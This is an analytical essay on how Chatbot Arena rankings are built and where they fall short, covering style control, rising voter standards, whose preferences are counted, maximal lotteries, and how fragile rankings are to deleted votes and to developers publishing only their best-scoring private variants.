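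LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, the difference between them in the formula is 0.405. If A's answers are also always one unit longer on the rescaled measure, length accounts for 0.249 of that difference. The remaining 0.156 is due to the models themselves and gives A an adjusted win rate of about 54%. One unit of length equals about 43 points on Arena's published scale, compared with 3 to 5 points for one unit of lists, headers or bold text.

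The formatting coefficients are small partly because long answers tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. This overlap makes it hard to separate voters' reactions to length from their reactions to formatting.

The adjustment changed the August 2024 ranking a lot, because many models were close together. Of the five models that had shared sixth place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved to fourth, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to ninth, GPT-4o mini to eleventh and Grok-2 mini to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

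Arena later added emoji and tone to the list. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat them 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and enjoy the result. When Arena adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting together, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The five categories don't distinguish warmth from flattery, so an answer that encourages a nervous user and one that praises a bad idea can both count as very positive.

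### When style is part of what people want

Style control makes sense if length and formatting lead voters to misjudge an answer, but they can also make an answer better. Someone resetting a router needs the steps in order, and a numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph. An answer to the tenant's question about the deposit may be longer because it mentions the deadline for going to court. If voters prefer these answers for good reasons, adjusting for style unfairly lowers the scores of the models that wrote them.

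LMSYS acknowledges part of this problem. When a model works through a reasoning question step by step, its answer is both longer and more likely to be correct. The formula accounts for length but not correctness, so its length coefficient of 0.249 includes some of the effect of correctness. The coefficient therefore overestimates how much voters like length for its own sake, and the adjustment penalises careful models.

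There is some evidence that voters use length sensibly, giving it less weight when a question needs only a short answer. In Arena's search section, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for questions that asked for a single fact. An adjustment that uses one coefficient for every prompt will therefore tend to correct too much for simple questions and too little for others, such as requests for detailed analysis.

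The adjustment can also leave real biases in place, because it removes only the effects of features that someone has thought to measure. Arena's first version ignored tone, which turned out to affect votes. A confident manner, familiar vocabulary or many irrelevant links could still sway votes in a ranking that controls for length and formatting. The name "style control" is therefore too broad, since nobody has a complete list of what counts as style.

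Researchers could measure how formatting affects votes by writing a plain and a formatted version of an answer, with the same content, and showing voters one or the other at random against the same rival answer. Any difference in the votes would then be due to formatting. To find out whether formatting helps people or only impresses them, researchers could also test how quickly and accurately people complete the task they asked about using each version. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

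Until there are such results, which ranking is better depends on the question. A company choosing a chatbot that its customers will like should use the unadjusted ranking, because its customers will see the formatting. The unadjusted ranking is also better for measuring preference alignment, since a liking for tidy answers is also a preference. Someone who wants to know which model has better content, and who can ask for shorter or plainer answers, should give more weight to the adjusted ranking. If the two rankings disagree about a pair of models, the votes alone don't show whether the presentation misled voters or helped them.

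### Voters who become harder to please

The same answers may also get different votes at different times. People often complain that a chatbot has become worse, when they may only have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu test this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,260,967 Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. They compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other times, so that differences between models couldn't affect the result.

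For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs of models met often in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose for every pair, and for all fourteen combined it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Voters became much less satisfied with both models from January to August 2024, as the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. These extra votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties hardly changed. Among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, with a margin of error of about two points either way over the whole period.

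Something other than the voters might have changed, and the researchers tested three possibilities:

- **Harder prompts.** On easy English prompts with a single turn, the share still rose by 1.30 points a month. It also rose in each of the seven most common languages.
- **Hidden changes to the models.** A company can alter a fixed version's hidden instructions or limit the length of its answers. For models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points a month.
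- **Changes to the website.** Arena's developers altered the voting page 56 times in this period. Within the stretches between changes, the rise was still at least 1.03 points a month.

Individual voters became stricter over time, so the rise didn't come only from fussier people joining. Among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair of models again. New voters were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote for each month later that they arrived. Encountering a strong model once didn't make a voter's next vote harsher. The researchers think people slowly adjust their standards to the best AI they have used, on Arena or elsewhere.

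The models improved greatly over the same period. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet across the whole site, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end, so this share did not reflect the improvement.

The evidence has some limits. Arena identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office. The records include labels for the prompts, such as language and difficulty, but not their text. Voters may have raised their standards, or they may have started to read more closely and find more faults, and it's impossible to tell which from the votes. The order of the models was also less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by up to nine points, although there were few votes and few models then. The data end in August 2024, so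 they don't show whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

### Why comparisons hold up better than ratings

These results support Arena's choice of comparisons over marks out of ten. In a comparison, the same voter judges both models on the same day, so a stricter standard affects them equally. If voters had given marks, a model tested in 2023 and an equally good one tested in 2024 would probably have received different scores. Of the eighteen fixed models with the most votes, seventeen had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company that tracked these votes for its own model would have thought the model was getting worse.

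Asking voters to compare answers doesn't entirely remove the effect of their strictness, because a rating that counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model depends on how often voters choose that option. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and 64% of all votes do. Its expected score is 60.7%, a lead of about 75 rating points. If stricter voters reject both answers more often, so that only 50% of votes pick a winner, its score falls to 58.3% and its lead to about 58 points, even though the models' order and voters' preferences between them haven't changed. Arena's ranking without ties avoids this effect if it also leaves out "both are bad" votes.

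Absolute judgements can still be useful if corrected for the drift. For each of the eighteen models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used all the other pairs to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month. When they subtracted this estimate from the model's results, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A site that keeps some old models in circulation can therefore use them to measure how much its voters' standards have changed.

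People judge answers differently when they compare them than when they rate them one at a time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared people's ratings of individual answers with their choices between the same answers side by side, and the two disagreed about 60% of the time. That figure overstates the difference, because it counts equal ratings followed by a choice as a disagreement, and a scale with few points produces many equal ratings. But ties don't explain all the disagreements, since people tended to give higher ratings to answers packed with information, yet to favour accuracy when they compared two answers directly.

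Psychologists found similar reversals long before chatbots. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes an example with two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and looking like new. People who see only one dictionary value the smaller one more highly, but people who see both prefer the larger one.

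*The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) explains why preferences can reverse when people compare options side by side instead of judging each alone. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they see another dictionary's count. Comparing the two side by side therefore gives weight to a feature that is hard to judge alone. Hsee tested the idea in four experiments with students, and a later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) found that it could account for such reversals in many studies.

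Arena's voters, like the people who see both dictionaries, compare two options side by side. Suppose one draft of the tenant's email opens clumsily but gives the landlord four legal reasons to return the deposit, and another reads smoothly but gives only two. The smooth draft may seem better on its own, because the tenant doesn't know that it leaves anything out. Seeing both drafts makes the omission obvious and leads to a better judgement. But comparison can also exaggerate differences that wouldn't matter in use. Someone who sees two correct answers together may choose the one with an extra table, even though they wouldn't have missed it if they had seen only the other answer.

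Most people use one chatbot at a time, so they judge answers separately. A vote on Arena is good evidence of which answer someone would choose if they could see both, but weaker evidence of how satisfied they would be with either one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that sites ask both which answer is better and whether each is good enough. Only one of Arena's four buttons, the one for when both answers are bad, records whether the answers are good enough. In the votes Arena now collects from its one-model chats, voters always pick a winner, so those votes don't record whether either answer was good enough.

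## Whose preferences are counted, and whether they fit one ranking

Voters who make no mistakes can still disagree, because people want different things from a chatbot. A ranking therefore depends on who votes and on how the site combines their votes.

### Who votes on Arena

Arena publishes its votes without the voters' age, country or occupation. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, studied disagreement among these voters and had to group them by the language of their prompts, the only information about them in the data.

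In January 2024, Chinese was the most common language after English, with 5% of conversations, and LMSYS counted less than 2% in any other language. By mid-2025 the mix had changed. Khalaf and colleagues used 37,109 votes on 23 models in the four most common languages. About 71% of these votes were in English, 13% in Polish, 10% in Russian and 7% in Chinese. Polish speakers had almost twice as much influence as Chinese speakers because they cast more votes, not because anyone decided they should.

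The mix of voters matters most for questions that have no neutral answer. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 Arena prompts about political or historical disputes, such as "Which country is right: Israel or Palestine?" Language models labelled each answer as balanced or one-sided, and about 6% were one-sided. In the 81 cases where one answer was one-sided and voters picked a winner, the one-sided answer won 54% of the time, although Jung and colleagues had expected voters to favour balance. The true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 65%. If most voters share a political view, a model could gain votes by agreeing with them, but 81 votes are too few to tell whether any model did.

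### What recruited samples show

Researchers can find out who their voters are by recruiting them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries to fill in a survey about themselves and then talk with 21 models in late 2023. These conversations on controversial subjects make up PRISM, which Findeis and colleagues compared with Arena. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The participants include samples from Britain and the United States that match the census for age, gender and ethnicity. Each sample has 300 people, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data.

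The rankings differed by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These are the largest differences Kirk and colleagues found, and some may be noise. In random samples of 100 participants, the ten best models were hard to tell apart, so a ranking from a modest regional sample can easily change by several places. The rankings also varied with the subject of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

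Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random groups of participants, gave each group its favourite model and checked how well that model suited other people in the same country. In the American data, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that the population rated slightly higher on average than the representative groups' choices, but these models suited non-white participants less well.

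No model suited most people. The most popular one in the American sample won 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Differences in taste don't explain all of this disagreement, because the same model's answers vary in quality.

The largest study of recruited participants comes from Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models by 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Participants chose their own subject, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or a tie. The researchers recruited people from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics.

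To calculate the ranking, the researchers gave each model a strength score shared across all groups, plus an adjustment for each group, then weighted the groups by their share of the census population. If people over 55 cast 10% of the votes but make up 35% of adults, their adjustment would get 35% of the weight. This corrects for an unbalanced sample, but only on characteristics that the researchers recorded.

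Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this difference must be noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should affect all three figures, and the figure for age is about twice the other two. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

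HUMAINE's participants also used the models differently from Arena's voters. About 72% of their conversations were requests for information, with health the most common subject, and only 2.4% were requests for technical help. Programming and software make up about 30% of Arena's prompts. Arena's ranking could be a poor guide for older people with questions about their health, although nobody can check this without knowing who Arena's voters are. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which benefits if developers prefer recruited participants to an open website.

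HUMAINE recruited a representative sample, but participants still found some qualities hard to judge. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, they called it a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Petrova and colleagues think ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to notice a difference in safety.

### What one number per model assumes

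Even with a perfect sample of voters, combining their votes into one ranking can hide disagreement. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each model a single strength score for all voters and all requests, and treats any remaining disagreement as chance. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, every voter might lean slightly towards A, or 60% of voters might always want A and the other 40% always want B. The formula gives the same ratings in both cases, but in the second, a company that offered only A would always disappoint 40% of its users.

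Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if voters with such disagreements compare every pair of models equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the models by their average win rate against the others. Ranking by this average is equivalent to an old voting rule called the Borda count. Arena weights its votes to imitate such equal comparisons.

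A model's average win rate depends on which opponents are included, so adding a near-copy of one model can change how the others rank. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B and 55% against C, while B wins 70% against C. A's average is 57.5% and B's is 55%. If C's developer then releases a second version that is practically identical to C, so that voters split evenly between the two, A's average falls to about 57% and B's rises to 60%. B now ranks above A, although the votes between A and B haven't changed.

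| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average after C is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 55% | 60% |
| C | 45% | 30% | – | 37.5% | 41.7% |

A leads at first. After the copy is added, B's large win over C counts twice and B moves into first place, although no voter has changed their mind. A still beats every other model in direct comparisons, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but Bradley–Terry now ranks it second. Khalaf and colleagues cite both problems as reasons to look for a different rule. Copies are a realistic worry because developers often release several close variants of a model.

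Sometimes no model beats all the others. Suppose three tenants compare a short email, a polite one and a thorough one. From best to worst, the first tenant ranks them short, polite, thorough; the second polite, thorough, short; and the third thorough, short, polite. Two of the three prefer short to polite, two prefer polite to thorough, and two prefer thorough to short. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when every individual is consistent. The three emails have equal average win rates, so Bradley–Terry would give them equal scores. But whichever email a company chose, two of the three tenants would prefer the same alternative.

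### How a small change in the voters can create a circle

Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of voters. They describe each result by its margin, the share of votes for one model minus the share for the other, so a margin of 0.6 means that a model wins 80% to 20%. English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 0.6. Spanish-speaking voters prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, also by 0.6 each, so their preferences form a cycle.

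The groups agree about everything except models 1 and 3, so the result depends on how many voters each group has. If 60% of voters are English speakers, the pooled margin of model 1 over model 3 is

0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Model 1 then beats both of the others and is the Condorcet winner. If only 40% of voters are English speakers, model 3 beats model 1 by 56% to 44%, and the pooled votes form a cycle in which each model beats one of the others and loses to the other.

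Bradley–Terry ranks the models 1, 2, 3 in both cases. When 40% of voters speak English, model 1 has an average win rate of 62%, model 2 has 50% and model 3 has 38%. Most voters nevertheless prefer model 3 to model 1, which a reader couldn't tell from the ranking alone.

### Lotteries instead of rankings

One alternative is a maximal lottery, a rule that voting theorists developed in the 1960s and 1980s. It gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The rule can be understood through a game in which two companies each secretly pick a model and a randomly chosen voter decides which is better. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a company that always picked the same model would lose more than half the time to a rival that knew its choice. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that a company using them to pick at random loses no more than half the time, whatever its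 rival picks.

With 40% English speakers in the example, the lottery picks model 1 with probability 5/11, model 2 with probability 1/11 and model 3 with probability 5/11. To check this, suppose a rival always picks model 1. The lottery gains nothing when it also picks model 1, loses by 0.6 when it picks model 2 and wins by 0.12 when it picks model 3. Its average margin is

(1/11) × (−0.6) + (5/11) × 0.12 = 0.

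The average is also zero against model 2 and against model 3. Each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so model 2 has a low probability because the margin between models 1 and 3 is small.

A maximal lottery avoids the problems in the earlier table. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the probability, so A would stay first however many copies of C appeared. Copies of a model divide its share of the probability, and the other models keep theirs.

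However, the lottery can change abruptly when the mix of voters does. In the example, model 1 gets all the probability when slightly more than 50% of voters are English speakers, but models 1 and 3 get almost half each when the share is slightly below 50%. The lottery can also neglect a group. When model 1 gets all the probability, Spanish-speaking voters receive it even though they prefer model 3 by 80% to 20%.

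Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries. The researcher decides how much of the votes' total weight could move between groups, and the method finds the probabilities with the best worst-case guarantee across the possible mixes of groups. The result is the ordinary maximal lottery if no weight can move, and the lottery that does best in the group it serves worst if all of it can.

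With full protection for both groups in the example, the robust lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time, model 2 one third of the time and model 3 never. In either group, it then wins at least 40% of votes against any model, while model 1 alone could win as little as 20%. Model 2 gets a share because, among Spanish speakers, it beats model 3, the only model that beats model 1. This protection leaves English-speaking voters worse off than if only their votes counted, because they would then get their favourite model every time.

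### What the lotteries find in Arena's votes

The ordinary maximal lottery gave all the probability to one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when applied to Arena's pooled votes from April to July 2025. The robust lottery, with full protection for the English, Polish, Russian and Chinese groups, spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. It is uncertain which models belong in this set, since OpenAI's o3 also gained a share when Khalaf and colleagues recalculated the lottery on resampled votes.

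To test the protection, they fitted the lotteries on 80% of the votes and checked them on the rest. More protection raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. It also made the lotteries more reliable. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on new votes than on the votes used to fit it, while with full protection the gap was about 2 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from spreading the choice over several models, which reduces the effect of a few misleading votes, and not only from respecting differences between languages.

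The evidence for particular disagreements is weaker. Khalaf and colleagues list the five pairs of models on which the language groups disagreed most. For one pair, voters who wrote in Chinese, Polish and Russian preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4, while voters who wrote in English preferred Claude. But that comparison is based on 5 votes in Chinese, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 54 in English. The 23 models form 253 possible pairs, so some would show a striking split by chance even if all the groups had the same preferences.

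A lottery is also less convenient than a ranking for a person who wants to subscribe to one chatbot, since that person learns only which models belong to the top group. A lottery suits a company that can offer several models or send different requests to different ones, and Khalaf and colleagues show how to add a limit on cost.

### Votes without strength of preference

Every vote counts the same, however much the voter cares about the difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. After the developer trains the chatbot on users' choices, it stops mentioning the grant. Most users are slightly happier, but some poorer students never learn how they could pay for college.

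Suppose that 80% of the users are wealthy and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grant changes the average by

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 points,

yet 80% of users vote against it. If the poorer students gained only 1 point each, mentioning the grant would lower the average by 0.6 points, but the votes would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When something that affects people's choices is missing from the data, such as their income, no method can always work out from comparisons which option has the highest average value, even with unlimited votes.

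Preference data can also omit the standard that each voter applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 52% for the one trained only on helpfulness and 25% for the one trained on both. Arena's ratings likewise blend its voters' different standards in unknown proportions.

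Part of the lost information is recoverable. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when the standards conflict. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time. It recognised helpful answers to harmless requests almost as well as the ordinary pooled model did (66% against 68%).

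Real votes contain a little information about strength, because people choose less consistently when they hardly care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much a voting rule can lose despite this. They assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses between two options by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own values in place of the shared strengths. As before, β describes how reliably people choose what they value more. A rule's distortion is

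distortion = highest possible average value / average value of what the rule chooses,

in the worst possible case. A distortion of 2 means that some other choice could have been worth twice as much to people on average.

Suppose that 20% of people value model A at 1 and model B at 0, while the other 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. If β is 5, the people in the minority choose A 99% of the time. Those in the majority care so little that they choose B only 62% of the time. The result is almost exactly a tie:

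0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50.

But A's average value is 0.2, two and a half times B's 0.08. With many models like B in the pool, a rule that uses only one vote per person has almost no chance of picking A.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one vote per person and a large number of options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Maximal lotteries reach this limit. Bradley–Terry can't match it, though its distortion is never more than the square of the limit, or about 6.4 in this case. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the model at the top of Arena could in theory be far less useful to the average user than another model in the ranking.

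They also warn that the loss could be unlimited if the site compares some pairs much more often than others, as Arena has done with new and highly ranked models. Arena weights votes to try to correct for this. Because these bounds describe the worst case, they don't show how much value Arena's ranking actually loses. To measure that, researchers would need to know how much voters care about the differences between answers.

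PRISM's sliders record something close to strength of preference, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's. Even if strength could be measured perfectly, counting it would raise a question of fairness. It would help the students who need the grant, but it would also give more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. Giving every vote equal weight is a familiar protection against this.

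### When one ranking is good enough

A defender of Arena can reply that every summary leaves something out, and that a single ranking is useful as long as most groups roughly agree. Theory partly supports this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled votes rank the options by average value if people's tastes vary in the same way around every option. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because one option divides people by income and the alternative doesn't. But a model that writes slightly clearer answers than its rivals is probably slightly better for nearly everyone.

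The data support the reply best for the top model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 96% probability of being first in HUMAINE after the census weighting, and it also came first on each of the four narrower qualities that participants judged. In Arena's pooled votes, the ordinary lottery gave it all the probability. This is possible only if none of the other 22 models beat it, so there was no circle at the top. Two very different groups of voters, one recruited and one not, favoured the same model in 2025. But its lead in HUMAINE was clear, and groups are more likely to disagree about models that are closer together.

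A single ranking is a poorer guide to particular tasks. Jung and colleagues found that rankings for some tasks besides data processing correlated fairly weakly with Arena's overall ranking: 0.70 for web pages and other software that users see, and 0.76 for simple factual questions. MiniMax-M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. It also ranked fourth for correct answers in a separate check of problems with a definite solution, so its success in mathematics wasn't only a matter of style.

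Category rankings largely solve this problem. Arena publishes rankings for several subjects, so a student who wants help with algebra can look at the one for mathematics. Category rankings help less when people disagree about the same task. If younger and older people want different answers to a question about back pain, a ranking for health questions would still average their preferences.

Dividing the votes further also makes each ranking less certain. The 2,565 Chinese-language votes in the data that Khalaf and colleagues used average about ten for each pair of models. Bradley–Terry has an advantage here because it uses every vote to estimate only 23 strengths, one per model, while a maximal lottery depends on 253 separate margins, one per pair. Ma and colleagues propose a compromise that learns from the votes on all kinds of request together, then predicts a separate set of winners for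 each task, language or group of users.

Such methods can only separate groups recorded in the data. Arena could ask a random sample of its voters for their age and country and compare the groups' rankings. If older voters on Arena also ranked the models differently, the site could weight votes by age, as HUMAINE does, or publish a separate ranking for each age group.

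## How easily a ranking can be moved

A ranking can change with the mix of voters, but also for reasons unrelated to taste. Arena may have too few votes to separate two nearly equal models, and some of its votes may be careless or dishonest. Developers may also tailor their models to the ranking, or test many versions and publish only the best result. More votes would help with near-ties and careless voters, but would do little to counter these practices by developers, who can learn from the extra votes too.

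### Two votes that decided first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined 57,477 Arena votes from a period when two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. They found that deleting as few as two votes, or 0.003% of the total, would change the leader.

Trying every combination of deletions would take too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between the two models. They then deleted the votes that contributed most and recalculated the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. This shortcut can miss a small set of decisive votes, so a ranking may be more fragile than the test suggests.

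Upsets move ratings the most. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives a model a 90% chance of beating an opponent, a loss lowers its rating about nine times as much as a win raises it. Both of the deleted votes were upsets: the second-placed GPT-4 lost to a much weaker open model. One user had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times, so the votes may have been mistakes. But the weaker model had suggested chatbots and image recognition for the CV, and a student could have preferred those.

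Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other rankings, including two from sport:

| Ranking | Who judged | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | Voters | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | Voters | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | Voters | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
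| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | Expert raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-Bench's ranking, which is based on 80 carefully written questions, was much harder to move than Arena's. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the expert raters, who were mostly graduate students, probably explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking was also fairly hard to move with an LLM judge. MT-Bench also covers only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

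The percentages exaggerate the contrast a little because they are shares of all votes, while every vote the researchers had to delete involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. An average model took part in about 1,800 votes on Arena, whose data covered 64 models, and about 1,100 on MT-Bench. Even so, 2 votes in 1,800 is a far smaller share than 92 in 1,100.

### What a worst-case deletion means

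If candidate A beats candidate B by 5,001 votes to 5,000, deleting two of A's votes reverses the result. The reversal shows that the two were almost tied, not that anyone miscounted. The two GPT-4 versions were also almost tied. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the data, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second to fifth models, they had to delete 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes. The increase shows that much of the ranking's fragility came from how close the leaders were.

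A worst-case deletion also requires someone to pick exactly the right votes. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of Arena's text votes, about 575 of them, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it kept first place in 97. In all the other rankings, the leader kept first place after every random deletion of 1%.

Arena's margins of error help readers spot near-ties, but a few votes can still change the ranking. When Huang and colleagues ranked the text models by their margins, as Arena does, deleting 29 votes changed which models shared first place. The margins account for chance in which votes Arena collected, while a worst-case deletion measures how much the result depends on a few of those votes. Neither check casts doubt on large differences, such as that between a leading model and a small one from several years earlier.

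### Careless and dishonest votes

Arena neither pays its voters nor checks that they read the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated how much harm careless voting could do. They took the same Arena votes that Huang and colleagues used, assumed they were all sound, and replaced some with random choices. They then tracked the ranks of three small models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st. With 5%, none of the three moved more than two places.

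If model A would win 60% of honest votes against model B, it wins 59% when a tenth of the votes are random, and its lead shrinks from about 70 rating points to 63. Other leads shrink in much the same way, so with enough votes the order should stay the same. The two moves of five places were in opposite directions, which suggests they happened by chance among closely matched models. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so each had few votes and a less stable rating.

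Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless, and careless votes are hard to find because they look the same as honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had separate criteria for qualities such as reasoning and organisation, and as much time as they wanted, but their agreement never exceeded 27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A site that excluded voters for disagreeing with others would therefore lose many conscientious ones.

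The researchers suggest looking at all of a user's votes together, since people agree more about which models are good overall than about individual answers. That would probably catch someone who clicks at random, but it could also exclude a person with unusual tastes.

Dishonest votes do more damage than careless ones because they all favour the same model. A 2025 study by researchers including Arena's Chiang, Angelopoulos and Stoica found that about a thousand dishonest votes could shift a ranking that had no defences. According to Zhao and colleagues, Arena protects its ranking by using bot detection, limiting how many votes one network address can cast in a day and comparing users' voting patterns with past ones.

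### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can move up the ranking without any bad votes. Companies often finish training with several versions of a model, and Arena lets them test unreleased versions under code names. By early 2025, LMArena had run more than 300 such tests and evaluated about 400 public models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, plus 16 in Arena's image section. Google tested ten between January and March. The companies didn't have to publish every score, so they could release the version that did best. The lead researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

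This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 10 points. About 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give an error of that size. Some of the ratings will be too high by luck and others too low. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will appear

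1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

better than it is. With two versions the expected advantage is about 6 points, and with 27 it is about 20. These are large amounts at the top of the ranking, where only 18 points separated first place from twelfth in September 2026.

The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, since two identical models with margins of about 21 points would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the objection still stands, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

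The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In one passage, the Cohere-led team reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another it reports about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objects that these numbers depend on how much the team assumed the versions differ. Arena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce roughly that much, because the highest score among 50 equally good versions is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points if the standard error is 5.

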